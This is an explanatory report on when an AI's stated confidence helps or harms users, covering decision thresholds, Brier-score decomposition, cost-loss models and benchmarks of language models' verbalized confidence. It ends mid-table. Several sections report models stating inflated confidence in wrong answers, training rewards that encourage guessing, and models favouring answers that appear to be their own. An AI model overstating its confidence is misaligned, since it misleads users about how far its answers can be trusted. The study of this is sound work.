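| Block | With a confidence display | No display |
|---|---|---|
| Display matched the aid's accuracy | 71% | 69% |
| Display unrelated to the aid's accuracy | 78% | 80% |

Scores are higher in the bottom row because the aid was better in that block, with 67% of its suggestions right compared with 50%. People did about two points better with an accurate display than with none, and about two points worse with a false one. We would expect this pattern if a miscalibrated cue is worse than no cue. But the differences are small and the no-display group had only 20 people, so they could easily be chance and don't contradict Price's overall finding of no difference.

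Price concludes that people relied on the false confidence values when they should have ignored them. In that block, people with a display were right on 74% of the trials marked 25% and 80% of those marked 75%, although the aid was equally good on both. They were also less willing to accept its suggestions on the trials marked 25%, averaging 2.65 on a scale from 1 (disagree at once) to 4 (agree at once), compared with 3.13 on those marked 75%.

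People in the no-display group, who saw no percentages, were also less willing to accept suggestions on the trials that would have carried a 25% mark, with an average of 2.78 compared with 2.99. So the trials themselves probably differed, perhaps in how obvious the aid's mistakes were. The false display may have added to the difference among people who saw it, but it can't explain more than a little over half of that difference.

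The false display might have done so little damage here because people could check each suggestion against the table instead of depending on the number, and because the number was mostly too low. An underconfident cue leads people to spend time checking advice that is probably right, but it doesn't often lead them to a wrong answer. An overconfident cue discourages checking. Price's experiment hardly tested that effect, because the only level that overstated the aid's accuracy did so by 8 points.

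## When a wrong confidence number costs more than it informs

An 8-point error in a confidence display may do the user no harm, or a good deal of it. With most advice, the user decides whether to accept it or check it, and a wrong number matters only if it changes that decision.

### When checking pays

Suppose it takes five minutes to check a chatbot's answer, and an error that slips through takes 20 minutes to put right. Checking pays when the chance of an error is more than 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. A user in this position should accept answers that are more than 75% likely to be right and check the others. That 75% is the user's threshold, *t*:

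t = 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of an undetected error)

The formula assumes that a check always finds the error.

The threshold for acting on a prediction varies enormously because the consequences of mistakes do. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats an example about colorectal cancer in which missing a cancer is 89 units worse than finding it, while an unnecessary procedure is one unit worse than none. On those figures, the procedure is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above about 1.1%. The threshold for the same treatment can also differ between patients. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a cancer operation that makes sense for younger patients at a 10% risk of progression and for older patients, who usually have less to gain, at 20%. If a model predicts a 15% risk, only the younger patient should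 have the operation.

A user who takes the stated confidence at face value accepts an answer if that number is above their threshold *t*, and otherwise checks it. A wrong number therefore does harm only when it and the true probability fall on opposite sides of *t*. If a chatbot states 95% confidence in its tax answers but gets 80% of them right, a user with a 75% threshold accepts them, as they would if it had stated 80%. A user with a 97% threshold checks them in both cases. Only users with thresholds between 80% and 95% make a worse choice because of the number.

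A badly calibrated cue can be harmless to a particular user. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, when the true rates are 20% and 80%. Its expected calibration error is 20 points, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would make the same choices with the correct numbers.

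When the number does change the decision, the loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Let *t* be the threshold, *p* the stated confidence and *q* the true probability, with losses measured in units of one undetected error. Checking an answer has a loss of 1 − *t*, and accepting it has an average loss of 1 − *q*, so accepting is better by *q* − *t*. If *t* lies between *p* and *q*, the user picks the wrong option and loses the distance between *q* and *t*. In the tax example, a user with an 81% threshold loses almost nothing by accepting, and a user with a 94% threshold loses 14 times as much.

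That loss is never larger than the gap between *p* and *q*, so the average loss over all answers can't exceed the ECE. It is often far smaller, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes ECE as a loose upper bound. But Hu and Wu show that for any miscalibrated cue, there is a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 where trusting the cue leads to a loss of at least the square of its ECE.

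### Averaging over users

A chatbot's developer doesn't know each user's threshold, but could judge the cue as a whole by assuming that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

Take an answer that is right. Users with thresholds above *p* check it needlessly, and each wastes 1 − t. If the answer is wrong, users with thresholds below *p* accept it when they should have checked, and each loses *t*. Adding up the losses gives

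right answer: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)² ÷ 2

wrong answer: ∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p² ÷ 2

Both results equal half the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The Brier score, which Parmar used for the storm forecasts, is the average of that squared gap over all answers. So the average loss for a user who takes the stated confidence at face value is half the Brier score. A wrong answer marked 95% gives a loss of 0.45, while the same answer marked 60% gives a loss of 0.18.

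*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to work by Shuford and others in 1966. The paper states it without the factor of one half, and some other papers double the losses to remove that factor, but a constant factor doesn't affect a comparison of two cues. Few researchers use the Brier score, though. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and fewer than 15% used it. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences.

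### The break-even condition

A cue's Brier score shows whether the cue is worth having only when compared with a baseline. The natural one here is the overall-reliability baseline, a user who knows what share of all the answers is right but not which answers are more likely to be right.

Call that overall share *a*, and take a group of answers that all carry the confidence *p* and are right with probability *q*. A user who knew *q* would make the best choice at every threshold. A face-value user makes the wrong choice at every threshold between *p* and *q*, which on average costs (p − q)² ÷ 2. The user who knows only the overall share makes the wrong choice at every threshold between *a* and *q*, at an average cost of (a − q)² ÷ 2. Weight each group by its share of the answers, *w*, and the comparison comes down to two quantities:

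calibration term = Σ w × (p − q)²

resolution = Σ w × (q − a)²

Averaged over evenly spread decision thresholds, the confidence cue is more useful than the overall accuracy figure exactly when its calibration term is smaller than its resolution. Resolution measures how much a user could gain by telling more reliable answers from less reliable ones, and the calibration term measures how much the user loses because the confidence numbers are wrong.

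The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the underlying formula in 1973:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Base-rate uncertainty is a × (1 − a), the Brier score of someone who always states the overall rate, a. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula from a group's expected score, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the groups, (p − q)² is the calibration term, and q(1 − q) is the uncertainty left within them, which equals the base-rate uncertainty minus the resolution.

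Forecasters use the same break-even condition. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) calls a forecast "useful" if its resolution is larger than its calibration term.

A perfectly calibrated cue has a calibration term of zero, so it can't do worse than the overall figure. This holds at every threshold as well as on average, because within each group the user picks the better option. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) argued the same for medical risk scores in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*. A cue with no resolution does worse than the overall figure, on average, if it has any calibration error. Price's false display had no resolution, because the aid was right 67% of the time at every level. Anyone who took its 25%, 50% and 75% at face value would have been better off, on average, with the single figure of 67%.

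Language models' stated confidence tends to do badly on both calibration and resolution. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applies the decomposition to two families of reasoning models and finds low resolution and a large calibration error caused by overconfidence. The researchers also used a probe, a small classifier, to read confidence from the models' internal states. This confidence had almost no calibration error and higher resolution, so the internal states contained better information about the models' accuracy than the stated confidence did.

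### What ECE can and can't settle

Researchers usually report ECE, which averages the gaps between *p* and *q*, while the calibration term averages the squares of those gaps. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the calibration term is at least ECE². If ECE is above the square root of resolution, the calibration term must exceed resolution, and the cue does net harm.

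A cue with a lower ECE may still do harm. No gap can be larger than 1, so the calibration term can't exceed the ECE, and an ECE below the resolution guarantees a benefit. Between these limits, whether the cue helps or harms depends on how the gaps are distributed. With a resolution of 0.04, the limits are ECEs of 4 and 20 points.

Three of the cues for the chatbot's ten answers had the same ECE of 15 points. They fall on different sides of the break-even point:

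| Cue on the easy five and the hard five | Calibration term | Resolution | Compared with knowing "80% overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0.0225 | 0 | Worse |
| 100% and 90% | 0.045 | 0.04 | Slightly worse |
| 85% and 75% | 0.0225 | 0.04 | Better |

The cue that shows 100% and 90% does worse than the one that shows 85% and 75% because all its error is on the hard questions, and one large gap adds more to the total than two moderate ones when the gaps are squared.

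Siegert constructs a more extreme case. An event has a true probability of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecast gives the exact probability in the first five cases, but it gives 100% when the truth is 55%. Its ECE is only 7.5 points, well below the square root of its resolution, about 17 points. Yet that one overconfident forecast makes the calibration term 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so a user would do better with the average of 30% every time.

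Siegert also shows that such a case can be hard to measure. In 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts each, the estimated calibration term had a standard deviation of about 0.012 and the estimated resolution term about 0.008, while the true difference between the two terms was less than 0.005. A developer with 250 test questions couldn't reliably tell which side of the break-even point this forecast was on.

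### A hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It labels 60 of them as 95% confident, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It labels the other 40 as 80% confident, and 22 of those (55%) are right. Overall, 70% of its answers are right.

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19

calibration term = 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.0385

resolution = 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015

The cue ranks the answers correctly, but the calibration term is more than twice the resolution. A user who takes the cue at face value has a Brier score of 0.2335, which is worse than the 0.21 of someone who knows only the overall 70% accuracy. The ECE of 0.19 is enough to show that the cue is worse than no cue here, because it exceeds the square root of the resolution (0.015), which is about 0.12.

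If the chatbot lowered both confidence numbers by about 8 points, to roughly 87% and 72%, the calibration term would fall to 0.015 and the cue would break even. Its ECE would then be about 0.11, so a cue with this resolution could be overconfident by 11 points on average without doing net harm.

For the user with the 75% threshold, accepting a right answer instead of checking it saves five minutes, which counts as 1. Accepting a wrong answer also saves five minutes but adds 20 minutes of repair work, so the net loss is 15 minutes, which counts as −3. Checking counts as 0. The table shows this user's total over the 100 answers, and the totals for a user who has less to lose from an error and one who has more.

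| Threshold (payoff for accepting a wrong answer) | Takes the cue at face value | Knows only the overall 70% | Knows the true hit rates | Has no cue and trusts every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (−1.5) | +25 | +25 | +30 | +25 |
| 75% (−3) | −20 | 0 | +12 | −20 |
| 90% (−9) | −60 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

At the 75% threshold, the face-value user accepts everything, because both 95% and 80% are above 75%. The 70 right answers bring +70 and the 30 wrong ones −90, for a total of −20, or 100 minutes lost compared with checking every answer. Someone who knows only that the chatbot is right 70% of the time checks everything and gets 0. Someone who knows the true hit rates accepts the 60 better answers and checks the other 40, for a total of +12, or an hour saved.

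A person who sees no number and trusts every answer also gets −20, so the inflated cue does no extra damage at this threshold. At the 90% threshold it helps this person, because the 40 worst answers are marked 80% and the person no longer accepts them, losing 60 instead of 200. But if people without a cue were suspicious and checked everything, the cue would leave them 60 worse off. As in the accountant's case, the effect depends on what people assume when an answer carries no cue.

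This cue helps no one compared with the overall-reliability baseline. Users with thresholds below 70% accept everything and users with thresholds above 95% check everything, whether or not they see the cue. Everyone in between does worse with it.

A confidence cue can have a higher ECE and still be no worse than no cue. In another of Hu and Wu's examples, half the predictions are 25% and always turn out wrong, and the other half are 75% and always turn out right. The ECE is 25 points, more than the chatbot's 19, but someone who takes the numbers at face value does no worse at any threshold than someone who knows only the overall rate of 50%. The 25% predictions are overconfident and the 75% predictions are underconfident, so each number is still on the correct side of the average.

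### Who pays for overconfidence

Compared with knowing only the overall 70%, the break-even cue, with its marks of 87% and 72%, makes no difference to users with thresholds below 70% or above 87%. Between those points, the gains go to users with thresholds just below 80%, and most of the losses fall on users who need higher accuracy than the answers have. The user with the 75% threshold now accepts the better answers, checks the rest and gets the full +12. That user would get it as soon as the lower mark dropped below 75%, when the ECE would still be about 0.14. But a user with an 85% threshold still accepts the 60 answers marked 87%, of which 80% are right, and loses 20.

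Averages over evenly spread thresholds hide these differences. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend plotting the average loss at each threshold instead, in a graph called a Murphy curve. A forecast whose curve lies below another's at every threshold is better for every user. They apply the method to four forecasts of whether the sun would produce a flare of at least a given strength the next day.

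| Forecast | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 |

Always stating the average rate would score 0.211, so all four forecasts are worth having overall. MCSTAT has about five times the calibration error of ASSA but sorts the days better. MCSTAT is better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and ASSA is better for those with thresholds above 50%.

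Real users' thresholds are also unlikely to be evenly spread. Flores and colleagues describe a medical critique of the Brier score on this ground, since it gives weight to trade-offs no doctor would consider. They suggest averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for some biopsies. Zhu and colleagues keep the full range but give more weight to the thresholds that patients are likely to have. Either correction could move a cue across the break-even point. For instance, if a chatbot's users all had thresholds above 80%, the cue that shows 87% and 72% would only do harm.

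Rothblum and Yona worked out which decision threshold minimises the worst possible regret for a user who knows a model's expected calibration error (ECE) but not where its errors lie. If the user's original threshold is in the middle of the scale, they should keep it, since the model might be wrong in either direction. If it is near either end, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, they should adjust it to favour the less harmful mistake.

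With the chatbot's ECE of 0.19, the middle range runs from 19% to 81%. The user with the 75% threshold falls inside that range, so they should make no change and still get −20. The user with the 90% threshold falls above it and should accept no answers, which turns −60 into 0. Publishing a cue's ECE would help the most cautious users, but others would also need to know that the error is overconfidence.

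Rothblum and Yona tested their rule on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission. For that group, using the model was worse than not using it at some thresholds. The adjusted threshold effectively removed the harm. A cue can thus be better than no cue for users as a whole but worse for some of them.

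### Forecasts with negative value

Since the early twentieth century, meteorologists have studied the choice between accepting a risk and paying to avoid it. In their cost-loss model, a user can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if it comes. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the rule that the user should protect whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. The same rule applies to a chatbot's answer if checking is the protection and an error is the bad weather, so the user should accept the answer unchecked unless the probability of an error exceeds *C* ÷ *L*.

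The model measures a forecast's value as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

value = (expense with only the average − expense with the forecast) ÷ (expense with only the average − expense with a perfect forecast)

Using "only the average" means knowing how often the bad weather occurs and either always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. A forecast has a value of 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does only as well as the average, and less than 0 if it does worse.

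An uncalibrated forecast can have a negative value for one user and a positive value for another. Suppose frost comes on five nights in 100. The forecast puts the chance at 15% on 40 nights, four of which have frost, and at 2% on the other 60, one of which has frost. The 15% should have been 10%. A road crew can spread grit for 10 units a night, and an untreated frost costs it 80, so gritting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. Richardson reports this ratio for winter gritting. The crew therefore grits on the 40 nights with a 15% forecast, at a cost of 400, and loses 80 on the frost it misses, for a total of 480. Never gritting would have cost 400, and a perfect forecast would have cost 50. The forecast's value is its saving over never gritting divided by the saving from a perfect forecast, which is −80 ÷ 350, or −0.23.

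An orchard can protect its trees for 4 units and would also lose 80 if unprotected trees were damaged. Its cost-loss ratio of 0.05 is at the top of the range Richardson gives for orchardists. With the same forecast, its total cost is 240 units, compared with 400 if it always or never protects, so the forecast's value is +0.42. The wrong number costs the orchard nothing because 10% and 15% are both above its 5% threshold, so it protects its trees either way.

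Forecasts can also have negative value overall. A forecasting centre can estimate an event's probability by running slightly different simulations and counting how many produce the event. With only a few runs, the estimate is often too high or too low by chance. Richardson shows that when the weather is hard to predict, such a forecast may score worse than always forecasting the event's average rate, even if the simulations have no bias. Estimating a chatbot's confidence by asking it the same question a few times could have the same problem.

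Relabelling the frost forecast's 15% as 10% would spare the road crew its extra expense. Richardson argues that users should get corrected probabilities and apply their own thresholds. A chatbot's developer could use test data to correct its confidence numbers in the same way, but the correction would hold only while users' questions resembled the test questions.

The examples Richardson collects also suggest where real thresholds lie. The ratio of cost to loss was 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.01 and 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, so protection was cheap compared with the loss in all these cases. If the effort of checking a chatbot's answer is similarly small compared with the harm from an undetected error, most users' thresholds will lie between about 88% and 99%. Overconfidence near the top of the scale would then cause most of the harm.

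Doctors face the same problem with risk scores. Rothblum and Yona describe a British evaluation of the Framingham score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. The score overestimated the risk, and for doctors who treated at a threshold of about 20% or higher, using it did more harm than good. In this literature, a score is harmful if it does worse than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one, which is again the overall-reliability baseline. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, consider that standard too lenient, because a score can beat both policies and still lose much of its potential benefit to miscalibration. The chatbot user with the 60% threshold is a mild example, since the inflated cue leaves that user no worse off than the overall figure would, but 5 units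 short of what correct numbers would bring.

### What the user already knows

Most users know more than the overall-reliability baseline assumes. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France and then for the details of an obscure tax rule can tell without a confidence number that the second answer is more likely to be wrong.

The break-even condition also applies to these users. With evenly spread thresholds, a person who replaces their own estimate with the chatbot's number gains exactly when the chatbot's number has the lower Brier score. In the example of 100 answers, if the 40 worse answers are all about tax, and the user knows how often the chatbot is right on tax and on everything else, the user's own estimates score 0.195. A perfectly calibrated cue that separated the same two groups would add nothing, and the inflated cue would worsen the score to 0.2335. An expert whose estimates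 scored 0.15 would do worse by adopting even the perfectly calibrated cue.

Users can also combine the cue with what they know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a piece of AI information as the extra payoff an ideal decision-maker could get by adding it to the information already present in the human's decisions. The value is low if the information is poor or if the person has already used it. In an online experiment, people improved more on their unaided decisions when they worked with a model that had more of this complementary information.

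Suppose a user has a good hunch about 50 of a chatbot's 100 answers, and the chatbot marks 50 answers "high" and 50 "low". Of the answers the user has a good hunch about, 80% are right, compared with 48% of the rest. The percentages are the same for answers marked "high" and "low". With the 75% threshold, the user earns 10 units by relying on either the hunch alone or the cue alone.

If a user has good hunches about the same 50 answers that the cue marks "high," having both still earns 10. But suppose the hunch and the cue agree only half the time, and that 24 of the 25 answers with both a good hunch and a "high" mark are right, compared with 16 of 25 in each mixed group and 8 of 25 where both are poor. A user who accepts only the first group earns 21. The cue adds 11 units only in the second case, although its calibration and resolution are the same in both. When it adds nothing to what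 the user can already see, it has no benefit to offset the harm from a wrong number.

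## How far language models' stated confidence is off

The worked examples used invented confidence numbers for their chatbots. A real model's stated confidence depends on the model, the question, and how someone asks for it.

### Ways to get a confidence number

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same reply. Another is to ask, after the model answers, how likely the answer is to be right. A third is to ask for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, and keep the most likely one. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that 78% relied on prompts like these. Most of the others trained the model to express its confidence.

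Many models now reason at length before they answer. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that when a model states its confidence determines what information the statement can draw on. A confidence score given before the reasoning can reflect little more than how hard the question looks.

All these methods produce verbalized confidence. The probabilities a model assigns to its words instead measure how likely that wording is, and a model that has learned a fact may split its probability among several ways of stating it. Confidence can also be estimated from agreement among repeated answers, but this requires several requests and fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

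*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these signals on 99 trivia questions. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row, calculated here, is the score of a user who knows only the share of answers that were right (91% for DeepSeek Flash and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5). A signal with a lower score than this user's passes the break-even condition.

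| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Confidence asked for afterwards | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.057 | 0.148 |
| Overall share right, and nothing else | 0.083 | 0.074 |

For both models, confidence stated with the answer was better than no cue. DeepSeek's confidence when asked afterwards was worse than no cue, because it averaged 78% on answers that were right 91% of the time. So how someone asks for a model's confidence can determine whether it is better or worse than no cue, even for the same answers. The exact scores are uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight. On four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

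Meyer and colleagues then varied how they asked for confidence in the same answers. In one prompt they asked for the chance that the answer was right, and in another for the chance that it was wrong. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. For those answers, a user who applied that threshold would decide whether to check or accept based on how a developer had worded a prompt the user never saw.

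### Why the numbers tend to be too high

One likely cause is the text that models learn from. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several collections of text and found that "100%" is unusually common in news articles, where people often use it to express certainty. In three of the four datasets they examined for teaching models to follow instructions, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many phrases were ambiguous.

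Developers then train models on human preferences, usually with a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will like. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores. A chatbot trained on such scores learns not to hedge.

Training on problems with checkable answers may add to this. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as an incentive to guess when uncertain. The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model was, which is why *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

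Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured the combined effect of this later training on six open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). On multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat raised ECE by another 2.7 points. These figures use token probabilities, but the trained models were also worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence.

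That last result conflicts with an earlier finding, reported by Ulmer and colleagues, that training on human feedback improves the calibration of stated percentages. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in all four options, three of which were wrong, so their ECE mostly measures how much confidence a model states in wrong answers.

They also found that models report more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers put the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence in the model's "own" answer was higher by an average of 18 points when models gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, the difference ranged from under 2 points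 for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

This suggests that showing the model its answer as though the user had written it could be an easy remedy. Doing so lowered the ECE of stated percentages by an average of 18 points in the experiment. But three of every four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have lowered ECE, and the gain could be smaller for the answers a model actually picks.

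### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose another measure of how much stated confidence is worth to people who act on it. As in the example of a hundred answers, a user with threshold *t* gains 1 for accepting a right answer, loses t ÷ (1 − t) for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining.

If the model states a confidence of *s*, users with thresholds up to *s* accept the answer and the rest abstain. Averaging over evenly spread thresholds gives

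right answer: ∫ from 0 to s of 1 dt = s

wrong answer: −∫ from 0 to s of t ÷ (1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average score across all answers. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.62.

An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), where *s* is the model's stated confidence. This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating.

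BAS measures losses relative to what a right answer saves, whereas the Brier score measures them relative to the loss from one undetected error. BAS therefore gives far more weight to cautious users, for whom one error outweighs many right answers, and its penalty for a wrong answer has no upper limit. Because of this, Wu and colleagues cap stated confidence at 99.99%, so a wrong answer marked "100%" scores −8.21 and cancels the gain from eight right ones. A model's BAS can depend heavily on a few such errors and on where the cap is set.

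Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the models got 8.5% to 33% right. Their ECE ranged from 49% to 84%, and all twelve had a negative BAS, from −3.86 to −0.48. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they got 75% to 92% right, and all had a positive BAS. Eight had an ECE below 7%, and the other four had an ECE between 10% and 15%. On competition mathematics, BAS ranged from −6.52 to 0.57.

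The models weren't necessarily better at judging themselves on medicine. GPT-4o mini got 9% of the SimpleQA questions right, 80% of the medical questions in MedQA and 12% of the mathematics questions. If its errors in confidence were all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 93%, 90% and 93%, which is nearly the same for each subject and roughly correct only for medicine. GPT-oss-120b adjusted its confidence more, but by the same calculation it still averaged about 70% on SimpleQA, where it got only 12% right.

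### What a score below zero means

A BAS below zero means that users who act on the stated confidence do worse, on average, than users who never accept an answer. This is different from a comparison with users who see no confidence number, because they may accept every answer, which would give an even lower BAS than following an inflated cue.

The overall-reliability baseline is the score of someone who knows only that a share *a* of the answers is right. It equals *a* + (1 − *a*) × ln(1 − *a*), which is never negative. The last column of the table gives this baseline for four of the models.

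| Model and questions | Share right | ECE | BAS with stated confidence | BAS with the overall share only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 21% | 71% | −1.30 | 0.02 |
| GPT-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 12% | 59% | −0.66 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SimpleQA | 19% | 68% | −2.97 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4, SimpleQA | 9% | 84% | −3.63 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 91% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-oss-120b, MedQA | 91% | 3% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
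| Llama 3.3 70B, MedQA | 84% | 4% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, MedQA | 81% | 14% | 0.39 | 0.49 |

On SimpleQA, stated confidence did worse than both baselines, which were abstaining and using the model's overall accuracy. On MedQA it easily beat abstaining, but mostly because the answers were good. Compared with overall accuracy on MedQA, stated confidence scored about 0.04 to 0.10 better for six of the twelve models, roughly the same for five, including GPT-4o, which was right 91% of the time, and worse only for Phi-4. Wu and colleagues give uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.07 for these scores, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

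Expected calibration error (ECE) did not capture all of the harm on SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68% and 69%) and ranked their answers by confidence about equally well, but Llama scored worse, at −2.97 compared with −1.26 for Mistral. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

### What recalibration can fix

To test recalibration, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 SimpleQA questions with known answers to fit a curve from each stated confidence to the share of answers that were right. They used isotonic regression, in which the corrected confidence never falls as the stated confidence rises, so the correction can't reverse the order of any two answers.

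They tried this with five models on 1,000 other questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from between 61% and 89% to between 1.5% and 6%. For GPT-oss-120b, 50 questions were enough to bring ECE down to about 6%, but with ten it was still 24%.

BAS rose too, but only to between 0.00 and 0.03, so the recalibrated confidence was no longer harmful but had almost no benefit. Low accuracy is part of the reason, but a cue that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have scored between 0.09 and 0.20, equal to the model's accuracy. For all five models, a user who knew only the overall share of right answers would have scored within 0.01 of the recalibrated confidence. So these models' confidence had very little resolution on SimpleQA, and recalibration can't add any.

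Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities also reduced the harm and required no test questions. It raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to −0.25, probably because a model that has to divide 100% among three answers is less likely to put nearly all of it on one. All five models still scored below zero, and their ranking of answers barely changed. Asking for confidence in a separate step lowered ECE, but Grok 3 Mini's BAS got slightly worse.

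### Training models to state their confidence

Another approach is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues developed a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The model states a confidence *q* with its answer and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 100% earns 1, a wrong answer at 100% earns −1, and a wrong answer at 0% earns nothing. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then p². The model does best by stating its confidence accurately, and it still earns more by being right more often.

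A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than the model's best answer. If the best answer has an even chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence would score an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. With the squared penalty, the best answer would score an average of 0.25.

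*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this idea by taking confidence from the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It is less certain that such rewards teach a model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues used a similar reward, and their training reduced ECE without improving the ranking of answers.

### Newer models and the break-even condition

Some of the latest models meet the break-even condition. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and reports the accuracy and Brier scores needed to apply the condition. The last column gives the Brier score of someone who knows only the model's overall accuracy.

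| | Share right | ECE | Brier score | Break-even Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

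Twelve of the 15 models passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke even, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed. Flash-Lite is one of the newer models in the test, so newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question, so not every model is overconfident.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a stricter baseline for most models, a Brier score of 0.1875, and count five models as worse than it. That is the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. It shows whether a model's confidence beats an honest guesser's, not whether the confidence improves on knowing how accurate the model is.

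The mix of questions probably makes the models' stated confidence look more useful than it is. A quarter were mathematics problems, which were easy for nearly all the models. Another quarter were impossible to answer without special access, such as a question about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A confidence cue gets a good deal of resolution just from separating these two types, which most users could do themselves.

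Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested a harder kind of work. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching finance and insurance documents. The "clean" condition included only the documents that contained the answers, and the "buried" condition added many irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports the results at each confidence level for two models, chosen because one separated its answers best and the other least. These results are enough to estimate the calibration term and the resolution.

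| Model and condition | Share right | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution |
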